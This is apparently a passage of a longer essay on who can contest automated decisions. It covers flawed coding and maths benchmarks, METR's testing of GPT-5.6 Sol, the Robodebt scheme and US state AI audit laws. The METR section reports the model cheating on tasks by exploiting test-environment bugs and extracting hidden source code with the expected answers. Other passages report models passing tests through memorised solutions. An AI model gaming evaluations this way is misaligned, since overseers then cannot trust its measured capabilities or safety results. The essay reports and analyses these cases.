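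OpenAI created SWE-bench Verified in 2024 by having three engineers review each of 1,699 candidate problems. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports a second audit, of 138 problems that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers examined each problem, and 59.4% of the problems had serious flaws. In 35.5%, the tests required details that a correct repair did not need. One set of tests ran only if the new code contained a function named `get_annotation`, which the task description never mentioned. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for work that was not in the description. One description covered a single fault in a mathematical function, while its tests covered three.

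OpenAI picked problems that its model kept failing, so the 59.4% is not the error rate of the whole benchmark. It does mean that at least 82 of the 500 problems (16%) were flawed. A model that solved every sound problem and none of the flawed ones would score at most 83.6%, and the best score had already reached 80.9%.

A good score was partly a sign that a model had seen the answers in training. GPT-5.2 solved 31 flawed tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one, the tests required a parameter that the description did not clearly ask for, and the model's written reasoning included both that parameter and when it was added to the software. Every leading model that OpenAI checked could reproduce parts of some problems or solutions from its training data.

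OpenAI stopped reporting scores on the benchmark and recommended SWE-Bench Pro, which has 731 public tasks. The Center for AI Safety's *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* explains that the center also adopted it for its public dashboard. In July 2026 OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* withdrew the recommendation, estimating that about 30% of the tasks were broken. An automated filter had flagged 286 tasks. Software agents investigated these, with a researcher making the final judgment, and found 200 broken. A separate review by five engineers per task found 249 broken. Neither review examined the 445 tasks that the filter had passed, so any broken tasks among them were not counted.

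SWE-Bench Pro's tests rejected some correct solutions and accepted some incorrect ones. If all 200 broken tasks had been impossible, no model could have scored above 72.6%, but the best score was 80.3%, so that model must have passed at least 56 of them. Some tests were too weak to catch an incomplete repair. The engineers reported this fault more than twice as often as the agents did. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*, the ranking service Artificial Analysis had already dropped the benchmark because some models copied solutions from the projects' histories.

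Errors have also been found in FrontierMath, a set of very hard problems that mathematicians wrote for the research organisation Epoch AI. In May 2026, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* announced that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems, and promised new scores after human review. *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* gives the result, published on 12 June: Epoch AI corrected 135 problems and removed 12, together 42% of the original 350. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) said the new version showed a significant increase in AI's mathematical abilities, though newer models may explain part of that.

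Once someone corrects a benchmark, its owner can regrade the answers. Correcting a grader used in training takes more work, because the model has already learned from the wrong judgments. The developer has to regrade the comparisons, retrain the model and test whether its behaviour has changed. The error is also harder to prove, because no mathematical proof can settle whether "oppose cruelty" requires a scene to end with a condemnation.

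### One model and three time horizons

Sometimes the score depends on an interpretation that no answer key can settle. In June, METR (2026), a non-profit organisation that tests AI models, tried to measure the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. A model's time horizon is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that the model has a 50% chance of completing.

GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any public model that METR had tested with the same setup. METR counts a model as cheating when it exploits bugs in the test environment or uses a strategy that the task forbids. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer. METR calculated the model's time horizon in three ways.

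| How METR counts an attempt that involved cheating | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval | What the number describes |
|---|---|---|---|
| As a failure (its standard rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours | Success within the rules |
| Not at all | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours | Success on attempts where it did not cheat |
| As a success | Over 270 hours | Not given | Success by any means |

METR does not consider any of these figures robust. Excluding the cheating removes all the data for several informative long tasks. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* reports that the tasks take people between a few minutes and a day, so the highest figure is far above the range the test covers.

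The best choice depends on what the reader wants to know. A company that wants software written honestly should care about success within the rules, while someone worried about a model breaking into computers might want to know what it can do by any means. The developer could benefit from either a high or a low number, because a high one is good advertising and a low one makes the model look less dangerous. METR had a standard rule before it tested this model and published the alternatives, so there is less reason to suspect that it picked a convenient result.

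METR concluded that the model did not reach the critical threshold for AI self-improvement in OpenAI's safety framework. Because METR had no reliable estimate of the model's time horizon, it based this conclusion partly on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had supplied and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities.

OpenAI's communications and legal teams also had to approve the report before publication. METR says it had an informal understanding with OpenAI that they would check only for confidential information, and that METR did not change its conclusions as a result of the review. But OpenAI could legally have blocked conclusions about risk that depended on non-public information, so METR warns readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight. The evaluation was still a useful outside audit, although OpenAI controlled METR's access.

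### Who could ask for a review?

A developer whose model gets a low score has a clear reason to challenge the grader, and usually has the engineers to do it. It has much less reason to report a test that its model wrongly passed, so if only the developer could appeal, corrections would tend to raise scores. Rivals could report those errors if they had the same access to the test, but they may not. For example, OpenAI funded FrontierMath and has exclusive access to a subset of the problems, so it can check questions that its competitors cannot see.

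Someone appealing a grade would normally want to see the hidden tests, but publishing them would let developers train their models on the answers. The benchmark's owner could instead show a disputed test to independent engineers, much as European courts can examine a trade secret without disclosing it to the person who requested it.

If a model trained with an automated grader ends a novelist's every scene with a moral, she cannot appeal a single decision, because the behaviour comes from thousands of grading decisions made before she used the model. She could challenge the interpretation of the grading criteria behind those decisions. If many users reported the same problem, the developer could have people regrade a sample of the original comparisons without seeing the grader's choices. This would be more like reopening a batch of benefit refusals than hearing one claimant's appeal.

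Outside researchers could do this work if they had the records. A study by He and colleagues used five open models in place of a developer's own grader, and Buyl and colleagues were limited to two datasets because so little of this data is public. A sample of real training judgments, with the principle and the grader's reasons for each, would let researchers check the decisions that shaped a model.

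About 1,000 American adults had a say in writing principles through Anthropic's Collective Constitutional AI experiment. They submitted more than 1,100 statements and cast over 38,000 votes. This gave them some influence over the principles, but no way to challenge a grader that later applied them badly.

The model itself is the strangest candidate to bring an appeal. Anthropic's constitution lists "several Claude models" among its authors, and Anthropic invites Claude to disagree with the document. But the company says it will balance any objections against other considerations, including commercial strategy, and does not promise to act on them. A modest improvement, though still a consultation rather than an appeal, would be for Anthropic to consult the latest model about every change to the constitution and say publicly when it overrides the model's objections.

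It is also hard to tell when a model's output amounts to an objection. Training on a set of principles may make a model more likely to endorse them, and its answers depend heavily on how people ask. Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Gap*, had 24 models choose between values such as truthfulness and privacy. When the models could also answer "equal preference" or "depends", they did so between 48% and 100% of the time. The researchers then measured the correlation between these stated priorities and the models' choices in concrete dilemmas, where 1 means the two rankings match. For one large Llama model, allowing neutral answers to the abstract questions raised the correlation from about 0.2 to 0.7. When models could give neutral answers in the dilemmas too, the correlation fell to around zero or below for many of them. A developer that asks its model only "do you agree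 or disagree?" may therefore record an objection or consent that a slightly different question would not have produced.

Models can help review graders even if it is unclear whether they have views of their own. For example, after a model submits a repair, the developer could show it the hidden tests and ask whether they require anything the description left out. If the model pointed to `get_annotation`, an engineer could confirm the fault by searching the description for that name.

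## Who answers for a delegated interpretation

An agency can pay Marta and correct every refusal like hers without anyone having to answer for the notice requirement. No person wrote that requirement, so no one has an obvious duty to defend it. But knowing who chose a reading isn't always enough to get it corrected promptly. In Robodebt, the Australian debt scheme, officials chose the reading and some knew of advice that it might be unlawful, yet it lasted about four years.

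### What accountability requires

Someone is accountable for a decision when they have to explain it to a body that can question the explanation, judge it and impose consequences. A surgeon is accountable to a medical board because the board can demand an account of an operation and take away her licence. An agency that describes its software in a blog post doesn't become accountable to its readers, because they can't impose consequences if the explanation is bad.

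Delegation can weaken every part of that relation. Suppose a contractor built the heating allowance system on another company's language model. The minister who issued the regulation can say that it does not mention advance notice, so the software must be at fault. The agency can say that the contractor's system passed its tests. The contractor can say that it gave the model the regulation word for word, and the employee who upheld a refusal can say that she relied on the model's explanation. All four statements could be true without anyone having explained why a claimant with a broken hip should have given advance notice of it.

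The body seeking an explanation may also be unable to question the person who can give it. A tribunal can question the agency, which may not know how the contractor set up the model. A parliamentary committee can question the minister, who has probably never seen the instructions. The people who made the important choices may then face no consequences. Taxpayers might fund the back payment while the contractor keeps its fee and the employee, who had the least say, gets a reprimand. Green warned of the same outcome, in which agencies would blame the human supervisor.

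Ministers and officials blamed each other before they had software, but if an official had required notice from Marta, someone could have asked that official why. If a model made the decision, the closest substitute is whoever decided to use it without checking how it interpreted "good reason", and the agency may not have recorded who that was.

### How an average became a debt

Australian income support depends on what a person earns in each fortnight, and recipients had to report those earnings. The Department of Human Services, which ran Centrelink, wanted to recover money from people who had reported too little. The tax office could supply each person's employment income for the whole year. The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026), a report on six people involved in the scheme, describes what the department did with that figure:

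1. It divided the year's income evenly among the fortnights.
2. It compared this average with the earnings the person had reported for each fortnight on benefits.
3. Where the average was higher, it invited the person to show that they had not under-reported.
4. If they failed to do so, it demanded repayment of the benefits that the supposed extra income would have reduced.

Suppose Tom earned $2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then lost his job and claimed benefits for 13 fortnights, truthfully reporting no income. His annual income was $26,000, which averages $1,000 over 26 fortnights. The software would calculate that he had an unreported $1,000 of income in each fortnight on benefits. If the benefit fell by 50 cents for every dollar earned, he would get a demand for $6,500 (13 × $500) even though he owed nothing. The method worked for people with steady wages, but many people on income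 support had earnings that varied a lot.

An average like Tom's is a fair reason to ask him a question, and could meet a trigger standard, in the terms used earlier for appeals. The department treated it as enough to establish the debt unless he produced evidence against it. Some of the debts went back to the 2010–11 tax year, so that evidence could be a payslip more than five years old. According to Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform*, some people could not respond to the letters because of disadvantage, disability or distress, and the government passed some debts to private collection agencies.

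This reading of the law predated the software. According to BTW Media, officials had used averaging before, and Robodebt was new in its scale, its online process and its expectation that recipients would supply their old pay records. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, the public inquiry that reported in July 2023, concluded that averaging as the department used it was neither accurate nor lawful. The Prime Minister of Australia's *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* puts the number of victims at more than 500,000. Canberra Daily's *Revealed* (2026) notes that the scheme was linked to a number of suicides.

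### Who knew

A second department, Social Services, was responsible for the policy and had advice from 2014 that calculating entitlements from averaged income might not be consistent with the law. Law Society Journal's *Crude, cruel and unlawful* reports that Social Services told Human Services in January and February 2015 that the law would need to change. On 20 February Scott Morrison, then Minister for Social Services, approved further work on the proposal by signing a document that mentioned a possible need for legislation.

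The proposal then went to the Cabinet committee on spending without the warning, as one of 51 from the social services portfolio. It disclosed neither the averaging nor the legal problem, and the committee approved it on 25 March. Ministers could have stopped the scheme, but they lacked the information that would have given them a reason to do so.

By the end of 2016, critics were saying publicly that averaging was inaccurate and possibly illegal. Human Services paused the scheme in January 2017, and the Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about the federal government, opened an inquiry. The Royal Commission found that Serena Wilson, a senior official at Social Services, did not tell the Ombudsman's staff about the 2014 advice when she met them that month. Her department later gave the Ombudsman a document containing the advice but falsely explained that the advice concerned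 an earlier version of the proposal. In April the Ombudsman concluded that the scheme was operating lawfully, and it resumed.

### Why tribunal rulings changed so little

A month before the Ombudsman's conclusion, the Administrative Appeals Tribunal, where people could appeal against their debts, had reached the opposite one. On 8 March 2017 one of its members, the law professor Terry Carney, gave the first of five decisions explaining why Robodebt was unlawful. In the Department of Social Services' *Questions on the Robodebt Royal Commission*, a minister in the government that later set up the inquiry cited the inquiry's finding of at least 424 tribunal cases about averaging. He was attacking political opponents, but the inquiry also criticised how the departments had treated the rulings.

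Human Services neither appealed Carney's decisions nor changed its practice. *Like reading your own obituary*, in The Canberra Times, quotes the inquiry's report as saying that the department "felt free to reject the reasoning". An appeal to the tribunal's second tier would have made the cases public. Without one, each winner got relief from a single debt, and the next recipient had no way to learn that the argument had worked.

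Staying silent also cost the agency little. If those 424 debts had averaged $2,000, giving them all up would have cost about $850,000, while a public ruling would have threatened every debt in the scheme. This gave the agency a reason to accept its losses quietly. A platform or an insurer has the same incentive when it settles with anyone who complains persistently and keeps applying its interpretation to everyone else.

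The Solicitor-General, a senior government lawyer, advised in September 2019 that aspects of the averaging broke social security law. According to APRA's *Robodebt Royal Commission* (2024), the government announced in November that it would stop raising debts based solely on averaged income. The Federal Court found the method unlawful late that year. The government later cancelled the debts based on averaging and promised to repay what it had collected.

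### Consequences, eleven years on

Catherine Holmes, who led the Royal Commission, called Robodebt a "crude and cruel mechanism" that was "neither fair nor legal". SBS reported that she advised against a compensation scheme because it would be too complex, and suggested using the money to raise income support payments. Compensation came instead through class actions, in which the government agreed to pay A$112 million in 2020 and another A$475 million in September 2025.

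The inquiry referred six people to the National Anti-Corruption Commission, which published its findings in 2026. The commission found that Mark Withnell, a Human Services manager, had engaged in serious corrupt conduct by intentionally misleading Social Services officers while they prepared the 2015 proposal. It made the same finding about Wilson for intentionally misleading the Ombudsman. It cleared the other four of corrupt conduct, including Morrison and Kathryn Campbell, a former head of Human Services. Neither Withnell nor Wilson faces referral to prosecutors, because criminal courts could not use key admissions they made to investigators.

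Several of the Royal Commission's 57 recommendations aim to stop officials from ignoring relevant tribunal rulings. According to the National Anti-Corruption Commission, the government has implemented the recommendations on budget proposals and on how agencies respond to the Ombudsman. In October 2024, Australia also replaced the tribunal with the Administrative Review Tribunal, which has a panel that can take up cases raising wider issues.

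Robodebt had every formal element of accountability. Officials had to explain the scheme to Cabinet and the Ombudsman, and a tribunal could overturn its results. But the explanations were misleading, and although the tribunal identified the error, it could not make the department apply its rulings to anyone else. The finding against Withnell came about eleven years after the conduct it concerned.

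### Deciding in advance who will answer

The legislative answer to cases like Pintarich's is to treat every output as the deployer's own act, which makes it harder for the deployer to disown what its software does. Australia's social security law, for example, allows computers to make decisions under the control of the department's Secretary. Under such a rule, Marta's agency would have to defend the notice requirement or withdraw it. But the rule holds the agency responsible without identifying anyone inside it. The department's responsibility for Robodebt was never in doubt, yet that alone did not stop the scheme.

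Colorado divides liability between developer and deployer, but only for discrimination. Greenberg Traurig's *Colorado Repeals and Replaces the Colorado AI Act* (2026) explains that each is responsible to the extent of its relative fault. If the deployer used the system as the developer intended, documented or marketed it, and the results were discriminatory, the developer is liable. If the deployer used it in some other way, the deployer is liable. A contract cannot require one company to cover the other's liability for discrimination, unless the deployer misused the system and the developer had supplied the required documentation.

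Colorado's division of liability gives developers a reason to test their products, but it can leave the injured person worse off. Suppose a rejected tenant wins $100,000, and the court finds the developer 70% at fault and the landlord 30%. Unless existing law makes them jointly liable, she must collect each share separately, and if the developer has gone bankrupt she gets only $30,000. She also needs enough evidence to show who was at fault, when all she knows is that she did not get the flat. She would be better off if she could claim the whole sum from the landlord, who could then recover the developer's share. Colorado's division doesn't apply to a plain misreading such as Marta's.

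An agency could instead require a named official to adopt each reading of the regulation before the software applies it. If 100,000 refusals rested on 40 readings, an official would have to review only the 40 readings, not every refusal, and could adopt the defensible ones and reject the notice requirement. With a language model, the agency would first have to discover the readings by running test cases and grouping the reasons in its output, and some readings would appear only after the system was in use.

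Signatures can become a formality, and frightened officials may pick a junior employee to sign. Robodebt also shows that officials can support an interpretation despite a warning. But a signature would at least have recorded who accepted averaged income as proof of a debt after seeing the 2014 advice, and when. The Ombudsman could then have asked for that specific record.

If a deployer publishes its adopted readings as official guidance, outsiders can object before they receive a refusal. Welfare lawyers could have recognised the fault in a published sentence such as "we treat one twenty-sixth of annual income as income for each fortnight". Publication also partly addresses Citron's complaint that programmers make new law without public notice. Some guidance would help people cheat, for example by revealing the amount below which an insurer never investigates. A deployer might therefore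 withhold thresholds but still publish how it interprets the rule's wording.

These measures work better together than alone. Attributing the output to the deployer gives the claimant someone to take action against, a signature identifies who inside the organisation must explain the interpretation, and publication lets people challenge it early. Dividing liability matters mostly afterwards, when the companies argue over who pays.

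### Individual appeals against audits

American proposals on automated decisions have mostly favoured system-wide measures such as audits and impact assessments, which are studies of whom a system might harm and how. European law requires such measures and also gives individuals rights to contest decisions. Colorado has recently moved somewhat towards the European approach.

People who favour audits object that appeals put the work on the people a decision has already hurt. Michigan had nine unappealed errors for every appealed case, which suggests that most of these people will not appeal. Separate appeals also hide patterns, because each reviewer sees one file. If a system refuses 12% of applicants from one district and 4% from another, any single refusal may look reasonable, and only someone with all the results can see the difference.

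Defenders of a right to contest accept that appeals are a burden but argue that good design can reduce it. In the United States, for instance, a cardholder who disputes a charge in writing can withhold the disputed amount while the bank investigates, so the bank bears the cost of delay in these ordinary disputes with private companies. Robodebt, by contrast, put much of the burden on the recipient. Defenders add that a reported 2% error rate may satisfy a regulator, but the people in that 2% can't learn from it that their own decisions were wrong.

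The dispute also concerns which errors each method can find. Auditors look for what they have thought to measure, so they can miss a misreading they share with the agency. Appellants bring facts and arguments that nobody planned for, such as a hospital stay that doesn't fit the form. Supporters of audits can answer that the appellants who do this well tend to be educated or to have lawyers, so a deployer that learns only from appeals will fix the problems those appellants have.

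Robodebt showed weaknesses in both individual appeals and system-wide audits. Appeals exposed the legal error in March 2017, but the department applied each ruling only to the case in question. The Ombudsman's inquiry examined the whole scheme, as audit supporters recommend, but cleared it after officials misled the investigators. The same officials might have been no more candid in an impact assessment. Comparing averaged incomes with real payslips for a few hundred people would probably have revealed the factual error, but someone with no stake in the result would have had to do it.

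A duty to escalate could combine the two methods. When an agency loses an appeal because of how it read a rule, it would have a fixed time, perhaps 60 days, either to appeal publicly or to apply the ruling to everyone in the same position. An auditor would check that it had done so. This duty would have made the agency choose between those options after Carney's first decision, about two and a half years before the Solicitor-General's advice. The agency might still describe a general misreading as an isolated mistake, so the auditor would need to read the rulings as well as the agency's summary of them.

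### Contestation and legitimacy

Appeals might matter even if audits found every error. In *Regulating for AI Legitimacy*, Abiri (2026) argues that people subject to automated decisions ask what right someone has to make them, as well as whether they are accurate. Abiri uses "legitimacy" in a sociological sense, to mean a widespread belief among those subject to power that its use is rightful. The main example is social media, where platforms let more people publish than any earlier medium had, but the public still came to resent that a few companies set the rules.

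Abiri proposes that recognised public institutions should write or supervise the important rules, and that people should receive reasons in forms they already understand and be able to contest the results. To contest a result, people need an accessible way to object, review by an impartial body, and a remedy that corrects the outcome. The provider should not control which cases the body hears, the body needs guaranteed access to the record, and a public register should show which appeals changed the rules. Robodebt's first-tier rulings would have failed this last condition.

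Abiri's argument relies largely on research by the psychologist Tom Tyler and others, which found that people accept unwelcome decisions more readily when they have had a say and received a respectful explanation. Abiri does not report a new experiment on automated decisions. People can also be wrong to believe that power is legitimate. Abiri cites a study from China in which the forms of law, without independent courts or guaranteed rights, made respondents see even online censorship as more legitimate. A company could therefore use a polite but useless appeals process to make people content with bad decisions. Abiri recognises this danger and argues that appeals help only if they can change outcomes. But if legitimacy is measured only by what people believe, a fake appeals process might work just as well until somebody exposed it.

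So the case for letting people contest decisions is stronger if it does not depend on public opinion alone. Marta has a claim to the allowance whether or not a hearing would improve her view of the agency. Abiri also argues that a fair appeals process can make the way a private platform applies its rules more acceptable, but cannot justify the company writing those rules. The same objection applies to an AI developer that writes its own principles and invites comments on them.

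### Auditing the developers

AI developers are themselves starting to face decisions about whether they followed a rule. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) describes Illinois's SB 315, signed in July 2026, as the first American law to require third-party audits of large AI developers. The law covers companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue that train models using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Each must write and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks, such as a model helping someone build a biological weapon, and must hire an auditor every year from 2028.

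Under Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, a developer and its auditor may not have a financial interest in each other, and the auditor's pay may not depend on the result. The audit report must describe whether the developer has "substantially complied" with its duties, explain any material deviations, and carry the lead auditor's signature. This signature is similar to the named official's in that a person still has to certify the conclusion, even if the auditor uses software to check thousands of documents.

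The framework must describe how the developer reviews risks before it releases a model or uses it "extensively" inside the company, and "extensively" leaves plenty of room for interpretation. Suppose 300 of a company's 6,000 employees use a new model for two weeks before the review is complete. An automated grader might find no violation because 5% of the staff is not extensive use. Another might find a violation because the model ran unattended on the company's most sensitive systems. The developer wrote the framework and chose the auditor, so it had some influence over both the rule and who would interpret it.

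If the grader finds a violation, the developer can dispute it with the auditor before the report is final, and can defend itself if the state seeks a penalty. A mistaken finding of compliance is harder to challenge because the people it endangers are not parties to the audit.

| Who might object | What they can do in Illinois about a mistaken finding of compliance |
|---|---|
| The developer | Correct it voluntarily, though it has little reason to |
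| The attorney general | Enforce the Act, but with no explicit right to see the unredacted report |
| An employee who works on safety | Report concerns, with legal protection against retaliation |
| A member of the public | Report a critical safety incident, which officials may review but do not have to |

DLA Piper's *The Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026) points out a gap in the attorney general's access. The developer decides what to redact, on limited grounds such as trade secrets and security, and sends the state the redacted version. The public also gets a summary and a redacted copy. If the auditor's reading of "extensively" appears in a passage the developer has removed, an outsider cannot tell there is anything to dispute.

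Outsiders also cannot sue under the Act, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026). The state can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for a repeat, which is at most 0.2% and 0.6% of the revenue of any company covered by the audit rule. An audit could still have larger effects. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) warns clients that audit findings may become evidence in investigations and lawsuits under other laws. But the Act's audit provisions provide no way to appeal the findings themselves.

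### California's auditors and the White House accord

A California law enacted in September 2026 requires anyone who audits an AI system for compliance with state law to register from 2029 (CalMatters, *AB 1405*, 2026). Auditors may not check systems they helped to build, and a person who held a relevant job at a company in the previous 12 months may not work on its audit. The audit report must disclose any important gaps in the evidence or access the auditor had. This disclosure would help a reviewer, but the law requires the auditor to give the report only to the company under audit.

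Any individual can report an auditor's misconduct, and the state may investigate and remove the auditor from the register. Before removal, the state must give the auditor notice and a reasonable chance to fix the problem or contest the removal. The law provides no other right to contest a decision. A debatable interpretation is not misconduct, so someone who believes that an honest and qualified auditor misread a safety rule has nothing obvious to report. According to CIO Dive, a companion law, SB 813, sets out how independent verification organisations can assess AI systems for compliance with state law.

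President Trump and six companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, signed a voluntary accord at the White House on 29 September 2026. According to the Associated Press, it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. The accord is not legally enforceable, so it cannot entitle anyone to an appeal, though a company could choose to offer one and later withdraw it.

A separate federal framework for reviewing advanced models supports an executive order of 2 June, but the government had not published it by early September. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) asks the president to release it. Until he does, outsiders cannot tell whether a favourable finding under the framework is correct, because they do not know what the framework requires.

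A limited right to challenge an auditor's interpretation would not require making a company's secrets public. Auditors could publish how they read each disputed term, as an agency could publish what it means by "good reason". Publishing the sentence that defines "extensively" would be enough to start with. Employees and qualified researchers could then file a reasoned objection with the attorney general, who would see the full report and could order a second auditor to decide the point afresh. Developers would fairly object that rivals might flood the process with complaints, so an objector should have to identify a specific reading and a plausible alternative.
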